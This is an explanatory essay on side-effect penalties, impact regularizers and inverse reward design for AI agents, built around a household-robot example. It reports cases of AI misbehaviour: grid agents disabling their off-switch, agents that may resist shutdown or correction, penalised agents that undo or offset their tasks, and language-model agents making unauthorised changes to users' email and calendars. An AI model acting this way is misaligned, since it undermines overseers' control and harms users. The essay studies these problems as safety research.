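Several AI safety papers note that incomplete objectives resemble the frame problem. Amodei and colleagues mention it in a footnote. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, call side-effect avoidance a version of the frame problem, because each action can have many effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) draw the closest parallel in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, where they say that fully specifying a task means considering everything the agent shouldn't affect, just as fully describing an action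 means considering everything it doesn't affect. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) credits Shah and colleagues with a similar observation about the part of a reward that governs behaviour whatever the task.

Klassen and McIlraith go a little further and treat both problems as deciding, systematically and with common sense, how to fill in what nobody stated. They note that the solutions often minimise change. The parallel in these papers is mostly about how much a designer would have to list. Extending it to merged objectives has to be argued for, and the analogy is weaker in some places than in others.

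"The vase will stay as it is" is a prediction. If the robot mops and the vase breaks, the prediction was false, and someone can add the missing effect. "The vase should stay as it is" is a norm, which a broken vase doesn't refute. Only people's preferences could refute it, and the robot can't observe those directly with a camera. It could therefore follow a bad norm for years without receiving any evidence against it, unless somebody complained.

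The prediction and the norm also need different justifications. The prediction relies on the fact that most actions leave most things unchanged. For the norm, Amodei and colleagues suggest that side effects tend to be bad on average because they disturb a status quo that may reflect what people want. That is a reasonable guess about a vase someone placed on the floor, but not about a dripping tap. The norm would preserve the drip as well, even though it is a nuisance and the prediction that it will continue is correct.

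The Yale shooting problem shows how an outcome can be wrong to predict but right to bring about. It is absurd to predict that the gun will unload itself during the wait before the shot, because nobody unloaded it. But a robot that wanted to keep the person alive should unload the gun during that wait if it has the chance.

Indifference provides neither the prediction nor the norm. A robot that maximises m + f may have a perfect model of the kitchen, foresee that Fast will break the vase, and still choose Fast, by 16 points to 14. Suppose instead that the objective deducts 5 points for a broken vase, but the model omits the breakage that fast cleaning causes. The robot then applies no deduction and again scores Fast at 16. To save the vase, it needs both a model that includes the breakage and an objective that penalises it.

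Klassen and McIlraith define a side effect as any fact that a plan changes although the goal didn't call for the change. Finding side effects under this definition also depends on the action descriptions. A planner runs the plan through them, so it misses any effect they leave out.

A default that is right nearly all the time can still be dangerous for an optimiser. Suppose a planner considers 1,000 plans, and its model predicts an intact vase for all of them but is wrong about ten. If the planner picked a plan at random, it would break the vase 1% of the time, and the risk would stay near 1% if it picked the plan that cleaned the floor best and the exceptions had nothing to do with cleanliness. But if those ten plans clean the floor best because they go straight through the place where the vase stands, the planner will choose one of them every time, and observation can correct the prediction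 only after the vase has broken. As with the scarce resources in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the harm comes from a link between the unmentioned variable and the score.

### Filling in objectives too early

The rule that completion should follow merging carries over to objectives when the completion is a norm. Suppose the household's cooking and cleaning authors each add "and nothing else should change". To put this in numbers, each subtracts one point for every point by which the other's variable moves from its starting value. The household starts with no meal and a floor at 3. The completed objectives are

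$$m - |f - 3| \qquad \text{and} \qquad f - |m - 0|$$

Careful scores 7 − 4 = 3 on the first and 7 − 7 = 0 on the second, for a total of 3. Wait scores 0 and 3, also a total of 3. Fast also totals 3, before any deduction for the vase. For every point the robot earns by cooking, it loses one for disturbing the meal, and the same happens with the floor. If the deductions were any larger, the best plan would be to stand still. This repeats the paint and heat contradiction, except that here "nothing else" includes the other author's entire task.

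If the designer merges first, meals and floors are both covered, and the only thing left to protect is the vase. Any deduction of more than 2 points for breaking it is then enough to make the robot choose Careful. (How to set such a deduction when nobody has listed the vase is the business of side-effect penalties.)

The analogy fails in one respect that favours indifference. Two completed descriptions of the world contradict each other because each rules out what the other asserts, but a zero in a sum rules out nothing. If the cleaning objective gives the vase zero points and a third objective gives it 5, the total is 5, so filling in the zero early makes no difference. Early zeros do harm only when the merging rule treats them as opinions, as Harsanyi's Pareto condition does.

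To complete an objective after merging, a designer has to know each component's scope. A finished indifferent extension no longer records that scope, but the ceteris paribus reading does, so the designer can still fill the gaps once all the components are together.

### When effects have effects

Both the prediction and the norm become harder to apply when actions have indirect effects. *On Action Theory Change* (2014) attributes the "ramification problem" to Finger's 1987 work: an action may have several effects that depend on one another, and stating them all explicitly is a huge task. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too. If the robot updates only its records of the cup and the cupboard, its records will still show the spoon on the shelf.

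Language models have made similar errors. *ProRAC* (2025), a method that has a language model work out the state of the world after each action, reports that models sometimes updated only some of the objects an action affected and missed the indirect effects, and sometimes left an object's state unchanged when the action should have changed it.

A general law can help with predictions. "Whatever is in a container moves with it" covers both the spoon and soup in a pan, without a separate entry for each, but somebody has to know the law. In the example of the gas flame and the flammable solvent, the cooking author lists the flame as an effect of lighting the stove, and the cleaning author lists vapour as an effect of using the solvent, but neither lists a fire. Even if the designer merges the two lists before completing them, the completed description implies that the kitchen doesn't burn,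 because each action on the list seemed harmless on its own.

A law about containers doesn't determine what should happen to the spoon. Under a strict norm that unmentioned things should stay where they are, the robot should take the spoon out of the cup and put it back in the cupboard, but someone who asked for tea would probably like a spoon. Some indirect changes are unavoidable. Klassen and McIlraith distinguish necessary side effects, which occur in every plan that reaches the goal, from discretionary ones, which a different plan could avoid. A robot can't mop a floor without wetting the mop, so a norm that prohibits all unmentioned changes also prohibits mopping.

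Delayed effects cause a further difficulty. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent must open the front door to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase inside the house. Predicting this requires a model of the wind as well as the door. Even with a perfect model, the norm is ambiguous, because the vase would have survived if the agent had stayed at home, but once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing.

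## Side-effect penalties: paying to leave unmentioned variables alone

A designer who can't list every vase can charge the robot for changing things in general. The robot may still break something if the task gains enough from it, so this is a softer rule than "change nothing else". *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* gives a form that covers most proposals of this kind:

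$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda\, d(s_t, b_t)$$

R_spec is the reward the designer wrote, s_t is the state of the world at time t, and b_t is the baseline state it is compared with. The deviation measure d measures the difference between the two states, and the weight λ sets the penalty per unit of difference. The designer has to choose the baseline, the measure and the weight.

If d is 1 when the household robot has broken the vase and 0 otherwise, any λ above 2 makes the robot choose Careful, just as valuing an intact vase at more than 2 points would. A penalty would have an advantage if d also responded to things nobody thought of.

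Such a measure would also count harmless changes. Suppose cooking and cleaning use up a bottle of soap, which counts as one more unit. Careful then scores 14 − λ, Fast 16 − 2λ and Wait 3. The robot chooses Careful only if λ is between 2 and 11, and above 11 it chooses Wait.

A flat ban on irreversible change would be worse than a penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* gives the example of an omelette, which nobody can make without breaking eggs. With a penalty, an agent will still break the eggs if the reward for the omelette is large enough, but it won't break a vase in its path just to save a few seconds.

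### Low impact

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wanted a very powerful system to be safe even with a crude goal like making paperclips. They subtract a penalty R from the goal u:

$$U = u - \mu R$$

Their baseline is the world where nobody managed to switch the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, they send the switch-on signal through something that has a tiny chance of blocking it, such as a wire in an unstable gas. If X is the event that the signal arrives, the AI can compare its predictions given X with its predictions given not-X.

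At the level of atoms these two worlds always differ. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe each world w by a list V_w of millions or billions of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of the penalty is the largest change the AI makes to the probability of any such list:

$$R = \max_w \big| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \big|$$

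Nobody has to care about the variables the penalty covers, which can include the air pressure in Dhaka. The idea is that an AI could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of them, even if its designers never thought of the particular disaster. That may work for takeovers, but it does little to protect a vase, because breaking one wouldn't affect variables like share prices in Shanghai.

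The penalty compares probabilities because small acts can have large effects that nobody could predict. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who gets apricots instead of biscuits and then swings a very close election. They don't want this to count as high impact, since many minor events could have swung the same election.

Taking the maximum seems a poor choice, though. Suppose a million lists are equally likely without the AI, and a million different lists are equally likely with it. The AI has ruled out every list that was possible before, but no list's probability has changed by more than one in a million, so R is one in a million. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" versions of the maximum could also work. Adding up the differences over all lists would catch this case.

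They also ask how such an AI could do anything useful. Suppose people need to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. A low-impact AI would refuse, because deflecting an asteroid changes a great deal. So they imagine two AIs, Alice and Bob, and penalise each one's impact only in worlds where the other is switched off. Alice computes the x-coordinate and Bob the y-coordinate. One coordinate alone hits nothing, so each AI can supply its own and still count as low impact, and together the two coordinates save the Earth. The trick fails if the AIs can move around and notice each other. (All of this was theory: Armstrong and Levinstein ran no experiments.)

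### Charging for lost options

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* measures change by what the agent can no longer bring about. The reachability of state y from state x is

$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi E\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount of at most 1. With γ = 1, reachability is simply the best available chance of ever getting there.

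A simple penalty would be 1 − R(s; s′), which charges the agent when it can't return to the baseline state s′. But this penalty reaches its maximum after a single irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase may as well break a hundred. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, breaking an egg would cost as much as setting the kitchen on fire. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over every state s″ in the set of states S:

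$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s'' \in S} \max\big(R(s'; s'') - R(s; s''),\, 0\big)$$

Suppose the household robot can redo any meal and any floor but can't mend a vase. Fast makes 121 of the household's 242 outcomes permanently unreachable, namely those with an intact vase. With γ = 1, its deviation is therefore ½, while Careful's is 0. The robot chooses Careful once λ exceeds 4. Neither objective has to mention the vase, but someone has to include it in the description of the states.

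This measure penalizes breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one, but the added penalty shrinks quickly with each breakage. If every vase is a separate yes-or-no variable, the first breakage removes half of the states, the second a quarter and the tenth less than a thousandth. The penalty for breaking a hundred vases is therefore less than twice the penalty for breaking one. Giving some states more weight than others could help, and *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* suggests learning those weights from human feedback.

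Krakovna and colleagues later derived a similar measure from a reason for caring about side effects at all, which is that people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. They draw a future task i at random, usually reaching some particular state, and pay the agent for still being able to do it. Leaving aside a factor that spreads the payment over time, the extra reward is

$$\beta \sum_i F(i)\; E\big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\, N_i(s'))}\big]$$

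where F(i) is the probability of task i, β is the weight on future tasks, and N_i(s) and N_i(s′) are the numbers of steps the task would take from the current state and from the baseline. If a task would take five steps by default and the agent's actions have raised that to eight, the payment falls from γ⁵ to γ⁸. If they have cut it to three, the payment stays at γ⁵, so the agent gains nothing by improving its prospects. In a deterministic world this creates the same incentives as relative reachability. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in such a world no policy earns more of this extra reward than the baseline policy does.

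The tests used small grids. In one, a vase stands on the shortest path. In another, the agent has to push a box aside and can either leave it movable or wedge it in a corner. Two more have coins behind boxes. The sushi grid tests whether the agent meddles. A conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer, and the agent can take the dish off the belt. The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per episode.

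| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| For future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory on a grid with only three boxes and three coins. The neural network could handle that grid, but about a third of the side effects remained.

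### Attainable utility

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, R_N, which can be random. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most reward of kind i that the agent could collect after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) gives the agent

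$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

If one auxiliary reward is for putting flowers in the vase, breaking the vase lowers that reward's Q_i, and the agent is penalized for the drop. Turner hopes that actions which disturb the agent's ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will usually disturb its ability to pursue the right one too. If so, preserving its ability to pursue the arbitrary goals should also protect its ability to pursue the right goal, even if that goal isn't in the set.

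Turner tested this on five grids with 30 random auxiliary rewards. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 2 for causing a side effect, but it never saw that deduction. Every agent in this table except the one without a penalty planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid.

| Agent | Box wedged in corner | Person knocked over | Off-switch disabled | Vase rescued, then destroyed | Moving pallet blocked |
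|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | avoided | avoided | avoided | avoided | avoided |
| No penalty | happened | happened | happened | avoided | avoided |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | avoided | avoided | happened | avoided | happened |
| AUP, inaction baseline | avoided | avoided | avoided | happened | avoided |
| AUP, charging only for losses | avoided | avoided | happened | avoided | avoided |

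Five random auxiliary rewards were enough to protect the box, so the agent didn't need a sample large enough to include something close to the right goal. The penalty weight, λ, needed more careful choice, because the agent never finished the task when λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode and any chance of auxiliary reward, so the scaled penalty for finishing was exactly 1 and the agent's net reward was 1 − λ.

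Turner then moved to SafeLife, a game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of living cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent earned points for building or removing certain cells, and the side-effect score measured how much it disturbed green patterns that were not part of its reward. This time Turner used one auxiliary reward, the output of a neural network trained to compress each view of the game into a single number. Turner trained each agent on eight levels, for about five million steps in most tasks, and tested it on the same levels.

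On the hardest task, where new cells kept appearing at random, the AUP agent earned 111% of the ordinary agent's reward with 39% of its side effects. It had 28% of the side effects on an easier building task and three quarters of them on a removal task. On a building task with more green cells, it had 63% of the side effects and earned less reward. A simpler penalty, for every cell that differed from its starting value, often led to fewer side effects than AUP when nothing else in the level was moving, but an agent with that penalty usually earned no reward on the hardest task.

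It isn't clear why one arbitrary reward works so well. Turner expected more auxiliary rewards to help, as they had on the grids, but four or eight did worse than one. A reward made from a random combination of pixels cut side effects by 48% on the hardest task but only slightly on the others. The results suggest that the penalty can work in a fairly complicated world, but they are little help to a designer choosing auxiliary rewards for a kitchen.

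Turner also worked out what problem such an agent might be solving. Suppose a person will reveal the true reward at some point, with probability p at each step, and the agent has no other way to learn it. Until then, the best policy is the one that maximises

$$(1-p)\,E[R(s)] + p\,E[V^*_R(s)]$$

with future steps discounted a little more heavily than usual. Both averages run over the rewards that might turn out to be the true one, and V*_R(s) is the best total the agent could achieve from state s under reward R. The sooner the agent expects to hear, the more it should care about keeping its options open. Turner warns that an agent with many options may also be good at preventing people from correcting it, which the model rules out by assumption.

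### Choosing a baseline

Measuring change from the starting state encourages an agent to interfere. In the sushi restaurant, the customer eats the dish if the agent leaves it alone, and the starting state can then no longer be restored. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* scored agents from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the best. Agents without a penalty scored 0.8 on this grid, while agents with a relative reachability penalty and a starting-state baseline scored 0 because they took the customer's food off the belt.

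The natural repair is to use an inaction baseline, which is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer eats either way, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose a belt is carrying a vase towards a fall, and the agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. In the inaction world the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting. Agents with the discounted version of relative reachability scored 0 on this task, while agents without a penalty scored 0.98, so here, as in the other experiment, the penalty caused the damage.

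Offsetting could easily happen in the household. Everyone goes to bed full if the robot cooks and hungry if it does nothing. Neither objective covers hunger, so a robot with an inaction baseline might cook an excellent dinner, collect its 7 points for quality, and throw the food away before anyone could eat it.

Turner's "stepwise" baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is therefore penalized for each change once, when it makes it, and undoing the change doesn't cancel the penalty. To detect delayed damage, the agent simulates what would happen after each choice if it did nothing further.

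This removes good offsetting along with the bad. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, an agent opens the front door to go shopping and is immediately penalized for the vase that the wind would break. By the next step, the broken vase is already the default outcome, so closing the door doesn't reduce the agent's penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues prefer to keep the original inaction baseline and give the task reward in every state where the task remains done, so that an agent that undoes the task forfeits the reward. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* objects that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the damage it does. Some tasks also have no moment of completion, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. In the household, rewarding the finished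 state works for the floor, because f scores the floor as the robot leaves it, but not for hunger, which nobody listed.

Doing nothing can also be a dangerous default. If an agent driving on a winding road takes no action, the car crashes. Any coffee in the car would spill in the crash, so a stepwise agent can spill it without penalty. Krakovna and colleagues answer that a baseline needs only to represent what happens by default, not what is safe, because its purpose is to separate the agent's effects from everything else. That seems fair for a robot that hasn't started yet, but not for one already holding a pan over a flame.

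### What counts as change, and at what price

A change to an unmentioned variable may be an improvement. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* describes a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for each kilogram of waste beyond what an idle plant would produce. The controller picks the reaction with the least waste, even if that waste is toxic and another reaction would release only oxygen, in a larger amount. No value of λ fixes this, because a high value shuts the plant down and a low value still permits the toxic waste. The penalty would also discourage capturing carbon dioxide, even if the controller found a free way to do it.

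One reply is to penalise only losses, as relative reachability does. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also penalises only negative effects, measured from a stepwise baseline. But Turner's table shows that an agent can then disable its off switch without penalty, because an agent that escapes being switched off has gained abilities compared with one that hasn't. Penalising gains as well as losses prevents this, but it also penalises a robot for fixing a dripping tap.

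To tell good changes from bad ones, the designer needs some idea of what people value, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. Shah and colleagues try to infer what people value from how they have arranged their surroundings. Measuring options can't replace this knowledge, because the options measured are the agent's own, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out about both AUP and the future-task method. If the robot wakes a child at three in the morning, the child will fall asleep again, so every state remains reachable and undiscounted relative reachability imposes no penalty.

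The size of a change also depends on how the designer describes it. If the states have separate entries for the vase, the flowers in it and the dry patch of floor beneath it, breaking the vase counts as three units, and the weight needed to protect it falls from 2 to ⅔. With enough detail, every action changes nearly every entry. Armstrong and Levinstein's coarse variables are meant to prevent this, but weather is chaotic, and a robot that moves an arm may change next month's rainfall even in a coarse description. Comparing probabilities, as they propose, would help more, because the robot can't predict how moving its arm will affect the rain.

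Someone must then choose λ. Turner suggests starting high and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein think this is unsafe, because a small decrease might take the agent from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. For the robot with the soap, the safe range is 2 to 11. A designer who starts at 25 and goes down in steps of 12 will see it stand still at 25 and 13, then break the vase at 1. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* avoided this difficulty in its experiments by picking the weight that scored best on the designers' true preferences, which were hidden from the agent but known to the experimenters. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight while the agent works, raising it after bad outcomes and lowering it after good ones.

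Another approach replaces the weight with an allowance. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes work by Saisubramanian and colleagues in which the agent reduces side effects as far as it can without losing more than a set amount on its task. With an allowance of 2 points, the robot may consider any plan that scores at least 14, and it picks Careful over Fast. An allowance is easier to explain to a household than a penalty per unit of change, but someone still has to know that 1 point is too little to allow Careful.

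### One penalty, or one for each objective

If several people write the components, each might sensibly add a penalty before handing their work over. When the cooking and cleaning components each subtracted 1 point per unit of change in the other's variable, Careful only tied with Wait. Suppose both also subtract 1 point for a broken vase.

| Plan | Cooking objective | Cleaning objective | Total |
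|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Careful | 7 − 4 = 3 | 7 − 7 = 0 | 3 |
| Fast | 7 − 6 − 1 = 0 | 9 − 7 − 1 = 1 | 1 |

Fast now comes last, so the vase is safe, but Careful still doesn't beat Wait, because each objective cancels what the other one gains.

A smaller penalty can fix this. With λ in place of 1, Careful scores 14 − 11λ and Fast scores 16 − 15λ, so the robot chooses Careful when λ is between ½ and 1. Even in that range, the robot gains little by working. At λ = 0.9, Careful beats Wait by only 1.1 points instead of 11, so a small penalty for using electricity would make the robot choose Wait.

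The range also depends on the number of authors. With n components, a gain of 1 point on one of them incurs a penalty of λ in each of the other n − 1. No gain is worth making unless λ is below 1/(n − 1), or about 0.056 for 19 components. An author working alone can't know how many others there will be, so nobody can set the right penalty until the components are merged, which removes the main benefit of writing them separately.

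Merging first is not quite enough. If a single penalty on the merged objective charges for every change, including changes to meals and floors, Careful scores 14 − 11λ and Fast 16 − 14λ. The safe range is then from ⅔ to 1, which is even narrower. The penalty has to leave out every variable that some component already covers. A charge for the vase alone protects it at any λ above 2, without taxing the dinner. (If λ is very large, this comes close to fixing the unmentioned attributes at their starting values, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved safe in their model.)

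Relative reachability considers every state and AUP uses arbitrary goals, so neither deliberately excludes the variables that a component objective already covers. Undiscounted relative reachability exempts some of them by accident. A robot that can always dirty the floor again isn't penalized for cleaning it, but it would still be penalized for using the eggs, which it can't undo. To exclude covered variables deliberately, the designer needs a record of each component's scope and a description of the world detailed enough to include the vase.

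### Unrequested changes by language model agents

Language model agents that handle email and calendars can do similar damage. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) observe that researchers have mostly studied these agents' side effects by testing for them, whereas reinforcement learning researchers added a penalty to the reward. Recent tests also compare what the agent did with what the user authorised, instead of with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

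*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives each of its 201 office tasks a list of permitted changes, including routine bookkeeping. Any other change the agent makes counts as collateral damage. For example, an agent asked to move a meeting might also send new invitations to outside partners. A program checks for such damage using the record of the agent's actions, with no human or AI judge.

Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both since superseded, attempted every task once. They made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The worst cases were ambiguous requests, such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there were two. The agents should have asked for clarification, but in 38.8% of these runs they acted without asking. On the other tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. Gemini 3.1 Pro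 had the lowest overall rate, at 5.5%, and Qwen 3.5 Plus the highest, at 25.9%. Some models that completed nearly the same share of tasks differed widely in the damage they did, a difference not visible in their success rates.

A list of permissions handles offsetting better than any of the baselines. The user authorised the change they asked for, so it never counts as damage, and the agent has no reason to undo it. But someone has to write the list for each task, and people don't always agree on where permission ends. Where human reviewers reached a clear majority, they agreed with the benchmark on 72 of 78 changes. Caution can also get in the way of the task, as it does with a large λ. In a smaller study of 115 tasks, instructing three models to seek confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but lowered task completion by 13 to 17 percentage points.

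Permissions raise the same merging problem as penalties. Suppose an agent has one instruction to reply to a customer about an outage and another to comment on the internal ticket for it. The agent can do both if a change needs permission from only one instruction, but it can do neither if every change must be on both instructions' lists of permitted changes, because the reply is missing from one list and the comment from the other.

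Kovalenko and Redchych attach the information to the tools instead. They label each tool by whether it computes something, reads something, makes a correctable change, or makes an irreversible one. The agent should ask before using a tool of the last type. Sending an email is irreversible because the recipients will have read it, even though a measure based only on the mailbox would count just one extra message. Training on such tools raised one small model's task success from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task. The habit of asking first carried over less well. A model trained without the labels tied the habit to the names of particular tools and lost much of it when the tools were new.

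## Inference: treating each objective as evidence about a fuller one

Side-effect penalties don't depend on why the designer left the vase out of the objective. If the designer tested the robot only in rooms without a vase, they had no reason to write a term for one, so the omission is not evidence that vases are worthless. A robot that knows how its designer tested the objective can therefore treat the vase's value as unknown.

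### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* turns this idea into a calculation. A trajectory ξ earns the reward w·φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) lists how much of each feature the trajectory contains and w holds one weight per feature. The designer writes some weights w̃, the proxy, and tries them out in a training environment M̃. Designers make mistakes, but they tend to keep a proxy that produces good behaviour in the test. If the true weights are w*, the model therefore sets the probability that the designer writes w̃ as

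$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi\big)$$

Here φ̃ is the average amount of each feature when a robot optimises w̃ in the training environment, and β measures the designer's skill. If β is zero, the designer picks a proxy at random, and if β is very large, the designer almost always picks one of the best.

Bayes' rule then gives the robot's beliefs about the true weights:

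$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^*\cdot\tilde\phi)}{Z(w^*)}\;P(w^*)$$

P(w*) is the prior, the robot's belief about w* before it saw the proxy. Z(w*) sums the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. Without Z(w*), weights that give every trajectory a high score would look likely no matter what the designer wrote.

If the training environment has no lava, the lava weight is multiplied by zero in the exponential and in every term of Z, so the proxy is equally probable under every possible lava weight. If the prior also treats the weights as independent, the proxy doesn't change the robot's beliefs about the lava weight.

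The weight of a feature that is present but never changes also keeps its prior. If an intact vase stood in the corner throughout every test, its weight adds the same amount to the exponent for every proxy, and the resulting factor cancels against Z. The robot therefore learns the same thing whether the designer wrote 0 or 100 for the vase, because both proxies would have led to the same behaviour in the tests.

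Computing Z exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every possible proxy. One approximation uses a random sample of proxies. Another treats the trajectories that w̃ produces as the designer's demonstrations and applies inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. A larger β then corresponds to more demonstrations.

### Lavaland

In the experiments, a robot on a grid had to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps had 5% lava, which the designer hadn't thought about. When the robot had a separate sensor for each terrain, inference combined with cautious planning reliably kept it off the lava, while a robot that took the proxy literally could drive through it.

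In a harder version, no feature stood for lava. The robot received 50 numbers for each square, with a different typical pattern for each terrain, and the designer fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. Lava differed from all three in ways the examples did not cover. Many rewards that fit the training map equally well therefore scored lava very differently, and the cautious robot avoided it. This is encouraging for variables that an objective does not cover, because the robot avoided a terrain that neither it nor the designer had a name for.

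The method did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target and then rewarded the labels. When a map had several lava squares, the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one as the target. The inference also requires that some weighted sum of the features can express the true reward. *Inverse Reward Design* gives the example of a robot that receives only each square's red, green and blue values, which probably can't express it.

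### Averages, worst cases and reference points

Knowing that a weight is uncertain doesn't by itself protect anything. Suppose the household robot's prior for the value of an intact vase is spread evenly from −5 to 5 points. If the robot maximises expected reward, it values the vase at the average, zero, and prefers Fast to Careful by 16 to 14. Unless it can learn more before it acts, maximising expected reward is the same as planning with the average weights.

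One way to avoid this is to start from a better prior, since most people would guess that breaking a vase is bad. Another is to plan for the worst case. In the Lavaland experiments, the robot drew a sample of weights from its beliefs and chose the trajectory with the best score under the least favourable weights in the sample.

But the worst case depends on how someone happened to describe the vase. Only Fast has an uncertain term if the feature is "broken", and only Careful has one if the feature is "intact".

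| Feature, with a weight from −5 to 5 | Careful, worst case | Fast, worst case | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Broken" | 14 | 16 − 5 = 11 | Careful |
| "Intact" | 14 − 5 = 9 | 16 | Fast |

The two features carry the same information, so a sensible rule should make the same choice with either one. But the worst-case rule treats each feature's zero point as safe, and the zero point is usually arbitrary. As *Inverse Reward Design* puts it, "Rewards need a reference point." The robot has to compare each plan with such a point before it looks for the worst case, and the appendix tests three candidates.

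With the starting state as the reference, the robot measures how much each plan improves on leaving things as they are. Careful improves on Wait by 11 points whatever the vase is worth. Fast improves on it by 13 points minus the value of the vase, which is 8 at worst. The robot chooses Careful under either description.

When the reference is the average of the training runs, the result depends on whether those runs included a vase. If an intact vase stood in the room in all of them, the robot again chooses Careful. But if the house had no vase during training, an intact vase and a broken one are both unfamiliar, and each has its own unknown weight. Apart from a constant that is the same for every plan, Careful's worst-case score is then 9 and Fast's is 11, so the robot chooses Fast and breaks the vase.

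The remaining candidate judges a plan roughly by how far it falls short of the best one available. Careful would fall 7 points short of Fast if an intact vase were worth −5, while Fast would fall only 3 points short of Careful if the vase were worth 5, so the robot chooses Fast.

In Lavaland, the average of the training runs worked best as a baseline, probably because the test maps resembled the training map apart from the lava. For the household, the starting state looks safer, but side-effect penalties use the same baseline, and it has the same drawbacks here. The width of the prior also plays the same role as the penalty weight λ. If the vase's value could lie anywhere from −h to h, the robot chooses Careful only when h is above 2. This caution also makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold.

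Worst-case planning depends heavily on whether the robot represents its uncertainty correctly. In Lavaland, taking the worst case separately at each step was more reliable than taking it once for the whole trajectory, because the latter required a single sampled set of weights to give pessimistic values to every type of square at once. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) reports a more serious error in AVRIL, an earlier fast method. On a grid of nine squares, AVRIL's standard deviation for the reward was below 0.2 on five squares where the correct figure was between 40 and 64. A worst-case planner that relied on AVRIL's figures would detect almost no risk on those squares.

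Bajgar and colleagues' method stayed close to the correct distribution on that grid, and they also trained it on raw pixels from two Atari games, which no earlier Bayesian method of this kind had done. Its users must still choose between planning with the average reward and planning cautiously. In a small example, the reward of every square is known except one, for which the agent's prior has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. The agent goes through that square if it plans with the average, but goes around it if it follows a risk-averse rule.

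### A separate reward for each environment

Ratner and colleagues extend the inference to several rewards, each written for a different environment. If the designer writes each one without regard to the others, the likelihoods multiply:

$$P(\theta^* \mid \tilde\theta_{1:N}, \tilde M_{1:N}) \propto P(\theta^*)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta^*, \tilde M_i)$$

where θ* stands for the true weights and θ̃ᵢ for the proxy written in environment M̃ᵢ. This merges objectives without giving any of them a say about features it never met.

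Suppose a designer tests the robot in a room with a vase and writes m + f, minus 3 points if the vase breaks. In a second room, which has no vase, the designer writes m + f. Adding the two rewards counts the meal and the floor twice but the vase only once. Careful then scores 28 and Fast scores 32 − 3 = 29, so the robot breaks the vase, although Careful wins 14 to 13 under the first reward alone. Inference instead multiplies the likelihoods from the two rooms. The likelihood from the second room is the same for every vase weight, so all the evidence about the vase comes from the first room. The robot left the vase intact there, which favours true rewards under which the vase is worth more than 2 points.

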